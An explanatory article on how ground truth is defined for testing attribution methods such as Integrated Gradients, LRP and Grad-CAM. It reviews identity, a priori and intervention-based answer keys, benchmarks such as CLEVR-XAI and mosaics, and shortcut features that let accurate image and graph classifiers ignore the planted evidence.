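# Ground-truth definitions for explanations of neural networks: identity, a priori and intervention-based

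## Attribution methods and the missing answer key

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through too many arithmetic steps for anyone to follow. The field of explainable artificial intelligence tries to make such decisions understandable. Its methods most often produce an attribution, which is a set of scores, one for each feature of the input, that measure how much each feature contributed to one output.

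To check whether attribution scores are right, researchers need a ground truth, an answer key obtained without the attribution method being tested. Ordinary photographs don't come with one, so researchers build artificial tasks designed so that they know which parts of each picture are important. They have defined "important" in three ways, which can produce different keys for the same picture.

### What an attribution is

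Let f be a trained model and x = (x_1, …, x_d) an input with d features. For an image classifier, f(x) is the score of one class, such as "dog". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a vector of d signed numbers, one per feature. A positive number means that the feature raised the dog score, and a negative number means that the feature lowered it. When the features are pixels, colouring each pixel by its number gives a heatmap.

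Heatmaps are local explanations, so their scores apply to one input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between local and global methods with a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. A global method assigns age one fixed importance, while a local method assigns it a separate score for each patient.

Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input x' that represents the absence of the features. For images, the baseline is often a black picture. These methods are usually designed to satisfy completeness, which requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x'), the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

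### The methods that recur

The gradient method requires the least computation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and kept the largest value across the colour channels. A high value means that a small change to that pixel would move the score a lot.

Gradients fail where the function has gone flat. Consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Between the baseline x' = 0 and the input x = 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at x = 1, so the gradient at the input is zero and the only feature there is gets no credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the gradient along the straight line from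 the baseline to the input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

In the example the integral gives the feature a score of 1, the whole of the change.

Two more methods work backwards through the network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) splits the output score into contributions from single pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back from each layer to the one before it, keeping the total constant. Grad-CAM goes back only to the last convolutional layer, where position information is still preserved. It uses the gradients flowing into that layer to produce what *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes as a coarse map of the important regions.

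LIME, SHAP and RISE treat the network as a black box and only compare its outputs on altered copies of the input. LIME fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the coefficients. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which adds features one at a time, records how much the output changes when each is added, and averages each feature's change over all possible orders. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP work from a sample. RISE covers the image with many random masks and scores each pixel by how high the class score tended to be when that pixel was visible.

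### Why correctness is hard to check

These methods often contradict one another about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered it in their own work. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

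The same team then measured the disagreement. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the pixel scores of Integrated Gradients and those of SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) was 0.001, about what two random orderings would give. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90, but they scored superpixels, which are patches of the image, so there were far fewer items to rank. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

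Some of this disagreement involves no error. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x_1, x_2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where x_1 is always the smaller number, so it attributes the entire change of 1 to x_1 and nothing to x_2. The Shapley calculation switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second feature is switched, so each feature gets one half. The function is completely known and both calculations are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

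Work since 2022 has looked for the causes. *GRANITE* (2026) traces the divergence between methods to how they divide credit among features that act jointly and how they treat correlated features. A single method can also give different results depending on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) gives the example of occlusion, which slides a grey square over the image and records the drop in score. Changing the size of the square can move the focus of the heatmap. The choice of baseline can also change the result. Sarpong and Commey show that for f = x_1 × x_2 at the input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients returns (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

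People cannot verify a heatmap just by looking at it. They can judge whether it is plausible, meaning that it matches what they would have pointed at themselves. But if the heatmap for "dog" highlights the grass, either the attribution method has failed or it has correctly shown that the network uses grass to recognise dogs. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, stresses that people cannot confidently tell these cases apart. A heatmap that highlights only the dog is no more reliable, because a faulty method might produce it for a network that uses the grass. Comparing heatmaps with boxes that people draw around objects has the same problem. For example, in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the network.

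Another test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the class score falls. But it may fall only because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded in 2017 that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between a bad attribution method, a badly behaved model and artefacts of the altered data. They turned to axioms, such as the requirement that a feature with no effect on the function's output must score zero. Axioms rule out some bad methods, but Haufe and colleagues object that axioms don't define a correct explanation. They criticize LIME more sharply, arguing that its inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of a correct result.

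### Explaining the data or explaining the model

"Which features matter?" can be a question about the world that produced the data or about the model that learned from it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed the difference with an experiment on SHAP. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. They computed Shapley values in two ways, which differ in how they fill in features not yet added. The interventional version ignores correlations with the features already present, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version uses values typical for someone with the known features, and it gave body mass index some of the credit.

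The second result is wrong as an account of the model but defensible as an account of the data, since body mass index carries information about the features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues argued that the choice of version should depend on the explanation's purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so needs an explanation of the model. In the researchers' test on real loan records, setting the top-ranked features to their average values lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the ranking came from the interventional version.

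A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response has little interest in any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated this case with real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a made-up drug response based on 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000. Here the observational version recovered more of the 40 genes.

The two questions can have different answers because an accurate model may not have learned the rule behind the labels. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even perfect accuracy on a dataset does not guarantee this, since some other pattern may predict the labels equally well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models of different types and finds that they can receive different attributions even when they make the same predictions. This is a problem for someone studying the data, but the attributions may still be accurate descriptions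 of the models, since the same predictions can come from different calculations.

Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines a correct explanation as one that names the features that influenced the model's prediction, even if the model relied on a spurious correlation. This is faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. Haufe and colleagues argue that faithfulness is not enough for most intended uses, such as scientific discovery or choosing a medical treatment, because those uses require facts about the data.

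### Three definitions, one picture

Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen image benchmarks that come with a built-in answer key. Between them the benchmarks had tested 32 explanation methods, most often Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, with eleven benchmarks each, and they did not agree on the best one. The review sorts the benchmarks by how their designers arrived at the key:

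- **Identity** (twelve benchmarks). The correct explanation is the target object, the part of the picture on which the label depends by construction.
- **A priori** (three benchmarks). The designers deduce the order, sign or size of each part's importance from the design of the task, before they examine any model.
- **Interventions** (one benchmark). A part's importance is the change in the trained model's output when someone removes that part.

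The line between identity and a priori definitions is not sharp. Of the sixteen benchmarks, BAM pastes objects into photographs of scenes, and BlockMNIST stacks a handwritten digit and a meaningless block. The review's text classifies BAM as a priori and BlockMNIST as identity, but its summary table reverses them. The totals are twelve, three and one either way.

A toy example illustrates the definitions. A network has learned to decide whether a picture contains a disc, and its input shows a white disc and a white square on a plain grey background.

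Under the identity definition, the disc is the target object. The answer key is a mask that marks each pixel as inside or outside the disc, and all the relevance should fall inside. A common measure is the share of relevance inside the mask, so a heatmap that places 70% of its relevance on the disc and 30% on the square scores 0.7. The mask doesn't specify how strongly the disc should count.

To illustrate the a priori definition, we can change the task so that both shapes matter. The network must now decide whether the disc has a larger area than the square, and f(x) is its score for "yes". A bigger disc favours "yes" and a bigger square favours "no", so the designer deduces that the disc's pixels should have positive scores and the square's pixels negative ones. A mask around the two shapes would lose this difference in sign. Mamalakis and colleagues built almost exactly this task in 2022.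 The deduction assumes that the network compares the areas the way the designer expected.

The intervention definition starts from the trained network. Go back to the first task and suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives the original picture a "disc" score of 0.90. Paint the disc over in grey and the score drops to 0.25. Restore the disc, paint over the square, and the score is 0.80. The importance of part j is

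g_j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

which comes to 0.65 for the disc and 0.10 for the square. The identity key for the same picture and the same network allows the square nothing. Both keys are right about something: the rule behind the labels ignores the square, and this particular network does not quite ignore it. If the designer trained the network again from a different random start, the 0.10 might become 0.02 or 0.20, while the mask would stay exactly where it was.

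## Identity: relevance should fall on the target object

The mask doesn't depend on the network, so a designer can produce it together with the picture and use it to test explanations of any network. But an attribution describes one network, so the identity definition needs an argument for why that network's explanation should match the mask.

### The definition and the argument for it

Number the pixels of a picture from 1 to N, and let M be the set of pixels that the target object covers. An attribution method gives each pixel p a relevance R_p. Under the identity definition, a correct attribution satisfies

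R_p = 0 for every pixel p outside M

and pixels inside M can have any relevance.

The argument for the definition has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The label depends only on the target object.
2. The rest of the picture carries no information about the label.
3. The network predicts the label accurately.
4. So the network uses the target object.
5. So a correct attribution for this network lies inside M.

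Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, built a dataset to satisfy these premises. Each picture shows one of six shapes (a filled or empty circle, square or triangle) in a random colour, size, rotation and position on a crowded background from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The network has to name the shape. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, so no background makes any shape more likely. Four networks of different designs reached about 99% accuracy on test pictures whose backgrounds were not used in training. They concluded that they could "reasonably assume" that the regions the networks used to decide match the masks.

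For this dataset, the step to conclusion 4 is sound. If the six shapes are equally common, a network that ignored them would be right about one time in six, so a network that is right 99% of the time must use them. Conclusion 5 is stronger because it requires that the network use nothing else, which accuracy can't establish. Suppose that a crowd of round faces in the background raises a network's score for "circle" from 0.95 to 0.97. The answer and the accuracy stay the same, but a faithful attribution would give the faces some relevance, which would count as an error because they lie outside the mask. Where premise 2 fails because the background helps to predict the label, accuracy no longer shows that the network uses the object at all.

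### CLEVR-XAI: a question selects the target

Many photographs show a single object near the centre, so a method that always highlighted the centre would do well on them. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, wanted pictures with several objects, only some of which matter. They started from CLEVR, an artificial dataset for testing whether networks can answer questions about pictures. Each picture shows three to ten computer-rendered objects on a plain grey surface. The objects come in three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, and may partly hide one another. The network receives a picture and a question and chooses one of 28 answers.

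The question determines the target. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the target is the only tiny cyan sphere in the picture. A different question about the same picture has a different target, so a method can't score well just by highlighting whatever stands out. Samek said in an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where he does research, that his team knows exactly where the network has to look because it controls both the picture and the question. Strictly, the team knows which object determines the answer, but not that the network relies only on that object (see conclusion 5).

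The researchers rendered 10,000 new pictures and generated two sets of questions. The 39,761 simple questions each concern one property of one object. Each comes with a mask of the target object and a second mask of all objects in the scene. The second mask is a weaker check, since the empty grey surface carries no information about any answer.

The 100,000 complex questions involve spatial relations, comparisons, counting and combinations with "and" or "or". Here it's less clear which objects are relevant. Every CLEVR question comes with a small program that computes the true answer in up to 24 steps, and many of these steps return a set of objects. Arras and colleagues used these sets to define four masks, from narrow to broad:

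- **Unique** covers the objects that the program must single out, such as the cube in "How many objects are left from the grey cube?"
- **Unique first-non-empty** adds the first non-empty set of objects found when going through the program backwards from the answer.
- **Union** covers every object returned by any step, except the opening step that returns the whole scene.
- **All objects** covers the whole scene apart from the background.

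In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, then the spheres among them, which leaves a small brown sphere. It then selects the other objects of the same size. The unique mask covers the brown sphere. The first-non-empty mask adds a small grey cube, a small purple cylinder and a small cyan cube. The union mask also includes a large purple cylinder, because it was one of the shiny objects selected at the start. Over the whole dataset, the four masks contain an average of 2.0, 2.5, 4.8 and 6.5 objects, from narrowest to broadest.

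### Relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues introduced two measures for comparing a heatmap with a mask. Both need one non-negative number per pixel, so the researchers first combined the relevances of the three colour channels.

Relevance mass accuracy is the measure from the disc example, the share of relevance inside the mask:

mass accuracy = (sum of R_p over the pixels in M) / (sum of R_p over all N pixels)

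Relevance rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. Let K be the number of pixels in M, and let T be the K pixels with the highest relevance. Then

rank accuracy = (number of pixels in both T and M) / K

The measures can disagree strongly. Take a picture of ten pixels, four of which belong to the target object, and two invented heatmaps:

| | Relevance on the object | Relevance elsewhere | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
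|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Heatmap B | 16, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 17/20 = 0.85 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Heatmap A covers the object well, but one very bright background pixel holds half of the relevance mass while taking only one place in the ranking. Heatmap B puts nearly all of its relevance on a single pixel of the object, so its mass accuracy is high, but three background pixels rank above the object's other pixels.

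Arras and colleagues intended both measures to reward heatmaps that lie mostly on the object, without requiring them to fill it. Mass accuracy does this, but rank accuracy favours heatmaps that fill the object, because it can reach 1 only if the K highest-relevance pixels are exactly the object's pixels.

### How the methods scored

The researchers trained a Relation Network, which combines every pair of positions in the picture with the question before it produces an answer. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. The researchers scored heatmaps only for correct answers, and one wrong answer shows why. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", apparently because it had used a small brown cylinder instead. Every method's heatmap for this answer had a mass accuracy of 0 when scored against the mask, even though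 the heatmaps may have correctly shown what the network used.

The table gives the average scores from 2020. Several of the methods are variants of those already described. Excitation Backprop is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with one rule for all layers, so the table's eleven rows cover ten methods. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet discard negative signals as they pass the gradient back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps of Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, whereas SmoothGrad takes the average.

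| Method | Simple questions, target object: mass | Simple questions, target object: rank | Simple questions, all objects: mass | Complex questions, unique mask: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
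| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The average target object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so an even heatmap would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. A heatmap that covered all the objects evenly and ignored the question would score roughly 0.16. Compared with these baselines, most of the methods produce heatmaps that clearly depend on the question.

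The scores are best cases, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that scored highest against the target masks. Of the three baselines they tried for Integrated Gradients, a uniform grey image scored 0.71, while the black image that the method's inventors had used scored 0.27. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. How the colour channels were combined also mattered, and the best options for mass accuracy squared the relevances. Squaring favours heatmaps whose peaks are on the object. If the relevance is 3 on the object and 1 elsewhere, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90. Someone without target masks couldn't tune a method this way and might get much worse heatmaps.

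Integrated Gradients placed 97% of its relevance on objects but only 71% on the target, so about a quarter went to other objects. To find the tiny cyan sphere, a network has to tell it apart from the other objects, and a Relation Network in particular combines information from every pair of positions. Some of the relevance that counts as error under the mask could therefore faithfully describe how the network finds the target. If so, LRP scored higher partly because it tends to leave this process out. Scoring against the mask doesn't show which of the two methods describes this network better.

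Arras and colleagues tested their assumption that the relevance belongs on the target. The assumption should be safest for colour questions, because an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself. On these questions LRP scored 0.87 instead of 0.85, and Integrated Gradients 0.70 instead of 0.71. They concluded that the network relies mainly on the target whatever the question. The result gives some support to the assumption, but they inferred what the network uses from the same heatmaps that the masks are meant to test. The test also doesn't address the search for the target, which colour questions require as much as any others.

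Other results suggest that the network itself causes some of the relevance to fall outside the target object. When the researchers kept only answers that the network gave with a probability above 0.99999, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90. They suggest that in less certain cases the network does not single out one object, so the relevance spreads over several. They also acknowledge that the masks leave out shadows, which a network could use to recognise a shape.

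### Mosaics: a grid of real pictures

CLEVR-XAI works only with its own rendered scenes, but mosaics extend the identity definition to photographs. A researcher joins several pictures of different classes in a grid, computes an explanation for one class, and checks whether the relevance falls on the cells that show it. The mask is the whole cell, so nobody has to outline the objects, and an existing network needs no retraining.

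Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, used grids of nine pictures, each from a different class. Their score for class c, which later work calls the grid pointing game, is

s_c = (positive relevance in the cell of class c) / (positive relevance in all cells)

A perfect heatmap scores 1, and relevance spread evenly over an n × n grid scores 1/n², or about 0.11 for nine cells. The grids use the pictures that the network classified most confidently, because there's no reason to expect relevance on a picture's cell if the network can't recognise that picture on its own.

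Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, used four pictures, two from the explained class and two from other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the first two, so random relevance scores 0.5. To check that the score depends on the network, they ran Grad-CAM on a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs and on a copy with random weights. The average Focus was 0.94 for the trained network and 0.49 for the random one.

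In 2021, they then compared six methods on twelve combinations of network and dataset. Grad-CAM averaged between 0.79 and 0.97 and LRP between 0.60 and 0.97. Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 and SmoothGrad from 0.50 to 0.58, so both were often close to chance. This ranking nearly reverses the CLEVR-XAI result, where Grad-CAM came last and Integrated Gradients third.

Much of the reversal comes from the size of the target. In the CLEVR-XAI network, four layers each roughly halve the picture's width and height, leaving Grad-CAM with a map of 7 × 7 values. Each value covers a patch of about 18 × 18 pixels, larger than the average small target (189 pixels in area). For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. A mosaic cell fills a quarter of the picture, so a coarse map does little harm there. The baseline may also have contributed, since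 Arias-Duart and colleagues used a black one, with which Integrated Gradients did badly on CLEVR-XAI.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, found that the large differences in the grid pointing game also partly reflect which layer a method explains and how smooth its maps are. Grad-CAM goes back only to the final convolutional layer, so it explains less of the network than Integrated Gradients, which goes back to the pixels. With both methods applied at the final layer, Integrated Gradients located the right cell about as well as Grad-CAM. Its pixel maps were too noisy, but blurring helped, and on one of the two networks tested, a heavily blurred map scored higher than Grad-CAM at the final layer.

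Mosaics also require a weaker assumption than CLEVR-XAI. A grey surface contains no evidence for any answer, but a photograph of one class can contain evidence for another. Arias-Duart and colleagues assume only that evidence for a class is more common in pictures of that class. In one mosaic of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM placed some of the relevance for "peacock" on the large round scale on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers, and the Focus fell to 0.49. The network had probably learned to recognise peacocks by round spots. If so, the heatmap was correct and should not have scored low. The researchers also use the metric to find features that a network confuses, by looking for pairs of classes with low Focus.

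Choosing confidently classified pictures doesn't remove the problem. Rao and colleagues describe a grid with two dogs of different breeds. The network classified each dog correctly on its own, but in the grid, the second dog affected the score for the first dog's breed. They concluded that many apparent failures in the grid pointing game may show features that the network uses, and they built networks with disconnected cells to exclude such effects.

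In their 2026 review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that people can use their own pictures with only five of the sixteen benchmarks, the ones based on grids. The others come with fixed artificial datasets.

### When part of the object is enough

A network may need only part of the target object. A few pixels of a large sphere are enough to report its colour, and a network may tell two species of bird apart using only the beak. A faithful heatmap would then highlight only the part the network used.

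A heatmap that covers only part of the object satisfies the definition, which doesn't require relevance on every pixel of M, but many measures penalise it. For example, a heatmap that is evenly bright on a quarter of the object and zero everywhere else has a mass accuracy of 1. Its intersection over union, a common alternative that divides the area the heatmap and mask share by the area they cover together, is 0.25. Domeniconi and colleagues use the cosine similarity between heatmap and mask, which is √(1/4) = 0.5.

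The choice affects Domeniconi and colleagues' results, because they treated cosine similarity as the true quality of a heatmap and used it to judge metrics that need no mask on their dataset. Their own metric, ARCC, had the strongest correlation with it, while Average Drop, which measures whether the network keeps its confidence when it is shown only the highlighted regions, had the weakest. If a network recognises a triangle by one corner, a heatmap of that corner scores low on cosine similarity, and a metric that gives it a high score looks unreliable.

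One remedy is to make the mask smaller. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, objected to tests that expect a heatmap to cover whole objects, because such tests treat explaining a network as the same task as detecting objects. They created an8Flower, a set of computer-generated flower pictures whose classes differ only in a chosen part. In one version, six classes differ in the colour of a single part. In another, twelve classes differ both in which part changes, such as the petals or the stem, and in its colour. The mask covers only the part that distinguishes the classes. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, use artificial pictures in which they label the distinguishing features separately from the object's location.

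Smaller masks reduce the problem but don't remove it. If a flower has five petals of the same size and colour, one petal is enough to identify the class, and a heatmap of that petal has an intersection over union of only 0.2 with the mask of all five. The designer can't shrink the mask further, because the network could use any of the five petals. Mosaics have the same limit on a larger scale, since, as Rao and colleagues note, they provide no ground truth for what is relevant inside a cell.

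### When the object is absent

Suppose the question is "Is there a green cylinder?" and the correct answer is "no". There's no target object, so the mask is empty. Every heatmap then has a mass accuracy of 0, and rank accuracy is undefined because it divides by the number of pixels in the mask.

Arras and colleagues left these questions out of their evaluation because they were ambiguous. If the program behind such a question first keeps the green objects and then the cylinders among them, the last set is empty, so the first-non-empty mask uses the previous set and covers the green objects. If the program keeps the cylinders first, the mask covers the cylinders. The picture, question and answer are the same in both cases, so what counts as a correct explanation depends on the order of two interchangeable steps.

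A mask of all objects is easier to defend. The answer is "no" because no object is a green cylinder, and turning any one of them into a green cylinder would change it. But this mask treats every object as relevant to the question, so only relevance on the background counts as an error. Even that is debatable, because adding a green cylinder in an empty place would also change the answer. Premise 1 fails here because the label depends on the whole picture.

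The problem also arises without questions in words, because any network that detects whether something is present, such as the disc detector in the earlier example, must also handle pictures where it is absent. One of the identity benchmarks in the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, seneca-img, inserts its target pattern into only half of its pictures. The other half have no pattern for the relevance to fall on.

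### Counting and comparing

Counting questions make the target hard to define even when it is present. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the unique mask contains only the cube, although the answer is the number of objects to its left. A heatmap that highlighted exactly those objects would score 0. The first-non-empty mask adds them but still excludes the objects to the right of the cube, which the network must also locate to leave them out of the count.

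Arras and colleagues also excluded counting questions from the scores, but for a different reason. The network answered only 72% to 93% of them correctly, depending on the type, which weakens premise 3. Questions that ask for a number or compare two numbers make up about a third of the complex set, so the published scores leave out a large share of the questions where it's least clear what the mask should contain.

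The target is clearer for questions that compare two objects. For "Are the red cube and the blue sphere the same size?", both objects matter and the mask covers both. But mass accuracy adds up the relevance over the whole mask, so a heatmap that highlights only the cube scores 1, even though the network can't answer reliably without the sphere. Rank accuracy would fall below 1 if the sphere's pixels ranked below the background. Similarly, a heatmap can score 1 on Focus by highlighting just one of the two pictures of the explained class.

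### What a yes-or-no mask cannot express

A mask has only two values, inside and outside, so it can't distinguish a case where two parts are both necessary from one where either is sufficient alone, as the comparison question shows.

The identity definition also makes no allowance for negative relevance. In a mosaic, a picture of a cat may lower the network's score for "dog", and a faithful attribution would then give the cat negative relevance. The strict definition requires zero there, while Focus and the grid pointing game ignore negative values. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz et al., 2024) extends Focus to include them. The extended metric counts positive relevance on the explained class and negative relevance on the other classes as correct, and the reverse as errors. It works only for methods that produce negative values. It also assumes that the other pictures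 count against the explained class instead of being neutral, and the peacock's eyespots on the iguana would violate that assumption too.

Finally, a mask can't show how much each object matters. If two objects both influence the answer but one matters nine times as much, the mask still covers both equally. A heatmap that divides the relevance 90 to 10 and one that divides it 10 to 90 both have a mass accuracy of 1, although at most one can be right. Judging which is more accurate requires a task designed so that the importance of each part is known in advance.

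## Whether an accurate model must use the planted features

Ground truth taken from a task's design is correct for a trained network only if the network solves the task as the designer intended. Researchers usually cite the network's accuracy as evidence that it does.

The strength of that evidence depends on a*, the highest accuracy that any rule could reach without using the planted feature. A network whose accuracy on new inputs is above a* must use the feature at least some of the time, but a network at or below a* may not use it at all. In the six-shape task on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds, a* is about one in six, so an accuracy of 99% is more than enough. In some benchmarks, however, a* is 1, so even a network with perfect accuracy may never use the planted feature.

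### A second feature that predicts the label

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey patch to a corner of each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depends on the digit, so a network can identify the digit from either the handwriting or the patch. In the test pictures, the shades are random, so a network that relies on the patch does badly.

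For the training pictures a* is 1, because ten shades are enough to identify ten digits. If a network relies on the patch, a faithful heatmap highlights the corner and scores close to zero against a mask of the handwriting. Randomizing the shades in the test pictures exposes such a network, but the designers could do this only because they knew about the patch. If they had made the test pictures the same way as the training pictures, accuracy would have stayed high. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes the same risk for a car classifier that relies on the highway behind the car. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, and test accuracy can be high as long as the test photographs also show cars on highways.

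Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, measured how much a shortcut of this kind can change the score against a mask. They pasted geometric shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds. In one dataset, every combination of foreground, background and colour was equally common. In another, some foregrounds appeared more often with particular backgrounds. Convolutional networks trained on the balanced dataset had an average test accuracy of 0.86, and Integrated Gradients placed 95% of its relevance on the foreground. With the imbalanced dataset, accuracy rose to 0.93 and the share on the foreground fell to 53%. Since the attribution method was the same, the share most likely fell because the second group of networks used the background. Without the balanced dataset for comparison, a reader would probably have taken the 53% as a failure of Integrated Gradients.

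### Pitfalls in graph networks

The clearest counterexamples come from graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, like atoms joined by bonds in a molecule. A graph neural network classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly passing information between neighbouring nodes. Benchmark designers generate random graphs and attach a small pattern, or motif, to each. A common motif is the "house", a square with a triangular roof. The motif determines the label, and its nodes and edges are treated as the ground-truth explanation.

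Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argued that these keys often don't fit the networks. Two later works, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), set out the pitfalls:

1. The network may learn only one of two motifs. It can answer "class 0" by default and switch to "class 1" when it finds a house. The default comes from a bias term, a constant that doesn't depend on the input, so the motif of class 0 plays no part in the decision.
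2. Part of a motif may be enough for the correct answer, so a faithful explanation may leave out the rest.
3. A trivial procedure may find the motif. If the motif always consists of a node's nearest neighbours, a method that highlights the neighbours scores well without examining the network at all.
4. The network may be a weak predictor that uses some other rationale.
5. The network's architecture may force it to process other parts of the graph too, in which case no faithful explanation can consist of the motif alone.

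*DT+GNN* (2022) clearly illustrates the first pitfall. It builds a graph network from decision trees so that people can read the network's rules. On a task with houses and cycles (closed rings of nodes), the network learned to recognize houses and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations matched the ground truth for houses but not for cycles, even though the network followed its rules exactly.

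Faber and colleagues designed three replacement tasks, which their published code names infection, community and saturation. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), they tested five explanation methods on networks with accuracies from 0.81 to 1.00. Tortorella (2025) addressed the mismatch between key and architecture with OpenGraphXAI, a suite of 15 datasets of real molecules. An algorithm searches the molecules for motifs that distinguish the classes, and it can tell apart only structures that graph networks can also tell apart. This guarantees that a network can learn the motif in the key, but the network may still learn something else.

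Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* that a network with perfect accuracy can also learn something other than the planted features. They trained three kinds of graph network, GIN, GC and GESN, on four artificial datasets. GIN and GC are convolutional networks with separate trained weights for each round of message passing. GESN repeats one step whose weights stay at their starting values. The best network of each kind classified every training, validation and test graph correctly.

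In the dataset BA2Motif, graphs of class 1 contain a house and graphs of class 0 contain a ring of five nodes. Both motifs have five nodes, but the house has six edges and the ring five. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, where a node's degree is its number of edges. In a graph of 25 nodes, the extra edge therefore raises the average degree from

2 × 25 / 25 = 2.00 to 2 × 26 / 25 = 2.08

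Fontanesi and colleagues report exactly these averages for the two classes. A network can classify every graph correctly by checking whether the average degree is above, say, 2.04, without detecting a house, so a* is 1. The same shortcut works on two of the other three datasets.

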